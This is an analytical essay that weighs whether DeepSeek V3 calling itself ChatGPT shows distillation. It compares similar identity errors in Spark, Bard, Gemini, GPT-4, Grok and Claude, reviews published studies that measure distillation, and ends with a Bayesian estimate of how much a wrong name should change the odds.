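V3's claim to be ChatGPT is not strong evidence of distillation, because the name a model gives does not reliably show whose answers it was trained on. Some models have named companies whose systems their developers had little reason to copy, and at least one model that learned heavily from OpenAI's models usually names its own maker.

### Spark, Bard, Gemini and GPT-4

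*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* collects several cases from before V3. The case most like V3's involves Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek. Spark appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it, and when a user asked about its programming interface, it linked to OpenAI's developer pages. V3 later made both mistakes. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and said the OpenAI links came from public datasets that many developers use. DeepSeek said something similar about V3's web data in 2025, and outsiders couldn't check either statement.

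Two Google chatbots have identified themselves as products of Baidu, a Chinese company. When a user asked Bard in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes, then denied that Google had developed it, and still named Baidu when the user switched to English. The later answers are weak evidence, because the user's question and Bard's first answer had already brought Baidu into the conversation. Gemini Pro, a later model, claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's chatbot Wenxin. Google had no obvious reason to copy Wenxin, so the name seems more likely to have come from Chinese web pages, though a supplier of Chinese training data could also have used Baidu's chatbot without telling Google.

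GPT-4 sometimes told developers that it was GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 on its older models' answers, but GPT-4 could have made this mistake without such training. Most of the text it learned from must have been written before the name "GPT-4" existed, and in that text the well-known OpenAI model was GPT-3.

### Grok and OpenAI's policy

Elon Musk's company xAI had a similar problem with its new chatbot, Grok, a year before DeepSeek. In December 2023 a user named Jax Winterbourne posted a screenshot of Grok refusing a request because it went against OpenAI's use case policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied on X that the web was full of ChatGPT outputs and that xAI had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok on web data. He said that the problem was very rare, that xAI would fix it in later versions, and that no OpenAI code had been used to make Grok.

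Simon Willison, who recorded V3's first wrong answer a year later, doubted this. He told Ars Technica that he had seen many open models behave as if they were ChatGPT, and that their developers had always fine-tuned them on text from OpenAI's interface or from ChatGPT itself. He thought it more likely that xAI's fine-tuning data had included ChatGPT's answers.

Willison's experience is relevant, but he could trace the cause only for models whose developers had published their fine-tuning data. A refusal that cites OpenAI's policy is also the kind of "customized message" that Khlaaf later took as a sign of distillation, but people often posted ChatGPT's refusals online to complain about them. The two accounts of Grok overlap, because an xAI engineer could have added a public fine-tuning dataset without realising that ChatGPT had written part of it.

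Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI on 30 April 2026. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. Savitt asked if that meant yes, and Musk said, "Partly." Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026) also reported that Musk said xAI had used OpenAI to train its own models.

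Musk's admission is credible because it hurt his own company. But he named no version of Grok and gave no date, so his testimony does not establish what caused the refusal in 2023. xAI could have accidentally trained the first Grok on ChatGPT text and distilled OpenAI's models for a later one. Musk also told the court that it is standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI". Validating a model can mean comparing its answers with another model's, which adds no text to its training data.

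Musk's remark about other companies may matter more for V3 than his remark about xAI. TechCrunch noted in *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* that people in the industry had long assumed American laboratories distil each other's models. If the practice is that common, DeepSeek may well have done it too, but this reasoning would apply equally if V3 had always named itself correctly.

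### Seven confused models out of 27

In November 2024, a month before V3 came out, *I'm Spartacus* tested 27 models with a set of 77 questions about identity. Seven, or 25.93%, showed some confusion. The researchers stopped questioning a model after its first mistake, so the result doesn't show how often each model erred. Most of the mistakes (63%) concerned who had created the model. Almost none involved wrong names or links, and the researchers inferred that developers had fixed those well-publicised errors. Spark, for instance, now answered every identity question with the same introduction. Developers can evidently suppress wrong names quickly, whatever text the model learned from.

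The researchers attributed the wrong names to hallucination, meaning that the models made them up, and ruled out copying because the confused models wrote differently from the models they named. To compare two models, they gave both the same questions and counted how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The distance between the models is √((p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …), where p₁, p₂, … are one model's frequencies and q₁, q₂, … are the other's. Two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were 0.9 apart, while the confused models were much further from the models they named.

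This comparison is decent evidence against repackaging, where a company sells someone else's model under its own brand, but it is poor evidence against training on some of another model's outputs. Suppose ChatGPT uses 25 nouns per 100 words and another model uses 20 (both numbers are invented). If the second model takes 1% of its style from ChatGPT, its count rises to 20.05, too small a change for such a comparison to detect. Yet a model can learn a name from far less than 1% of its fine-tuning data.

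The measure also gave inconsistent results across question sets. An earlier DeepSeek model and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, had similar output patterns on one set, but pairs that were similar on that set could differ considerably on another. The comparison also left out Hailuo AI, one of the models that misidentified themselves, because it had no programming interface for collecting answers.

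A bigger problem is that the study assumed developers were acting in good faith. It expressly set aside cases in which a company uses a rival's interface and falsely presents the result as its own work, so it could not rule out deliberate copying. "Hallucination" also describes the mistake without explaining it. A model that makes up an answer must still have learned the name "ChatGPT" from somewhere, and the dispute over V3 is about how text containing it reached the training data.

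### V3's scores

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, put automatically varied questions about developers, partners, locations and technology to eight models, including V3. On their strict measure, which counts only answers in which a model identifies itself as another known model or company, V3 scored 0.25. On their hardest measure, which also excludes questions containing identity-related keywords that could have suggested the name, it scored 0.07. The wording of the questions may therefore have prompted most of the mistakes counted by the strict measure. These scores aren't comparable with Beyer's five wrong answers out of eight, which came from asking V3 directly what it was.

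V3, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Lee and colleagues took high scores as a sign of more distillation, but their own comparison of base and fine-tuned models undermines that interpretation. On the strict measure, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.211 in its base version and 0.000 in its fine-tuned version, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288 and 0.082.

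Fine-tuning only adds training text, so it can't have reduced the amount of ChatGPT text Qwen was trained on. The strict score seems to depend largely on how well the developer taught the model its own name. V3 scored 0.25 after fine-tuning, about the same as the Qwen and Llama models scored before fine-tuning. That fits Mowshowitz's guess that DeepSeek had not effectively trained V3 to say which model it was.

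Microsoft's Phi-4 supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed to learn from GPT models, yet it did not have the highest score. Most of its answers gave Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, as its developer, and the researchers concluded that Microsoft had carefully prepared the identity examples. Microsoft deliberately used a great deal of another model's output and still produced a model that usually names its maker.

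The researchers also measured how closely each model's answers resembled those of GPT-4o. Another language model scored the resemblance from 1 to 5, based on style, logic and content. As a check, the researchers counted the two-word sequences the answers shared. The table shows some of the results, with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the reference.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o (1 to 5) | Shared two-word sequences (0 to 1) |
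|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.141 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.240 | 0.269 |

V3's score from the judge was much closer to that of the other version of GPT-4o than to Llama's, but on shared wording V3 scored close to Llama and well below Phi-4. V3's answers may have been organised like GPT-4o's but worded differently, or the judge's scores may have reflected something other than shared origin. The subject of the questions also matters, because good solutions to the same problem tend to look alike whoever wrote them. On mathematics questions, V3 scored 4.130 and Claude 4.114, although the researchers considered Claude one of the least distilled models.

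When the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the test's own data, the judge's similarity score on one set of questions rose from 3.554 after the first pass to 4.222 after the third. But it would have risen in the same way if those answers had entered the training data by accident, so neither this score nor the identity scores can show whether the training was deliberate. At best, both measures can suggest that V3 learned from ChatGPT's writing, which DeepSeek has more or less conceded for the base model.

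### Western models that name DeepSeek

American models have also claimed to be Chinese ones. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a survey of 102 models in which DeepSeek V3 named another model in 16% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by the American company Anthropic, gave wrong names only in Chinese. The post quotes it saying that its name was ChatGPT and, in reply to another question, that DeepSeek had developed it.

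A larger survey on the same forum, *Who do LLMs self identify as* (2026), found the same kind of mistake. When asked in Russian, one Claude model gave its name as DeepSeek-V3. The survey covered 190 models, used plain questions such as "Who are you?" and left out providers that secretly add a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Two Claude models had about the same error rates through Anthropic's own interface as through Amazon's, so their errors are unlikely to come from a middleman swapping in a different model.

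Anyone who treats V3's wrong name as proof that it was distilled from ChatGPT would also have to conclude that Claude was distilled from V3. But Anthropic would have gained little by doing that, since most people ranked V3 below Claude even in 2024. A better explanation is that much of the chatbot text available in Chinese now comes from DeepSeek, just as most of it once came from ChatGPT. Anthropic hasn't published its training data, so this too is an inference.

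A reader of the earlier post asked whether a wrong name always means that a model trained on the other model's output. Another commenter called this extremely unlikely, because some models that were trained on text from before 2022 and never taught a name claim to be Siri or Alexa. The commenter didn't name any such model, but if the claim is right, it is a good counterexample, because a developer is unlikely to train a language model on Siri's answers.

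The errors also varied by language, which suggests gaps in fine-tuning. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, according to *Who do LLMs self identify as*. Alibaba may have written its identity examples mainly in Chinese, and what the models learned from them may not have carried over to other languages.

Consistency might be a better clue to distillation than a wrong name alone. Some models in the larger survey gave more than a dozen different names, which suggests that they had no settled identity. By contrast, when Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got its name wrong, it nearly always said Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large scale. By the time of Kimi K2.5, several famous model names appeared on the web, so a strong tendency to give one of them needs explaining. In 2024 ChatGPT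 was by far the most likely name for a model to pick up by accident, so V3's tendency to give that name is weaker evidence of distillation.

### How much should a wrong name change the odds?

Bayes' rule puts a number on this comparison. It multiplies the odds of distillation before considering V3's name for itself by a likelihood ratio to give the updated odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a distilled model gives a rival's name, divided by the probability that a model whose training data contains ChatGPT text only by accident does so.

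The probabilities here are invented. Suppose 60% of distilled models would give a rival's name, compared with 30% of models that picked up ChatGPT text by accident. A distilled model is then twice as likely to give a rival's name, so someone who began at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of distillation. If the second figure is 50% instead, a distilled model is only 1.2 times as likely to do so, and the same person should move from 50% to 55%.

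The cases above suggest that the ratio is closer to 1.2 than to 2. Phi-4's case suggests that distilled models often give the right name, and those of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 suggest that models can give a wrong one without distillation. The ratio could even fall below 1 if developers who distil are especially careful to delete the other model's name. If 30% of distilled models and 40% of the others gave a wrong name, a wrong name would lower the probability of distillation from 50% to about 43%.

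Beyer's five wrong answers justify applying the ratio only once, because they all came from the same weights. After the first showed that V3 might call itself ChatGPT, the other four mainly showed how often it did so, which depends heavily on how well DeepSeek had trained it to give its own name. Applying the ratio of 1.2 five times would wrongly give a combined ratio of about 2.5 and a probability of 71%.

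The starting odds of distillation can matter more than the wrong name. Someone who believes Musk's remark that AI companies generally distil each other's models might start at 80%, or 4 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the name raises those odds to 4.8 to 1, or about 83%.
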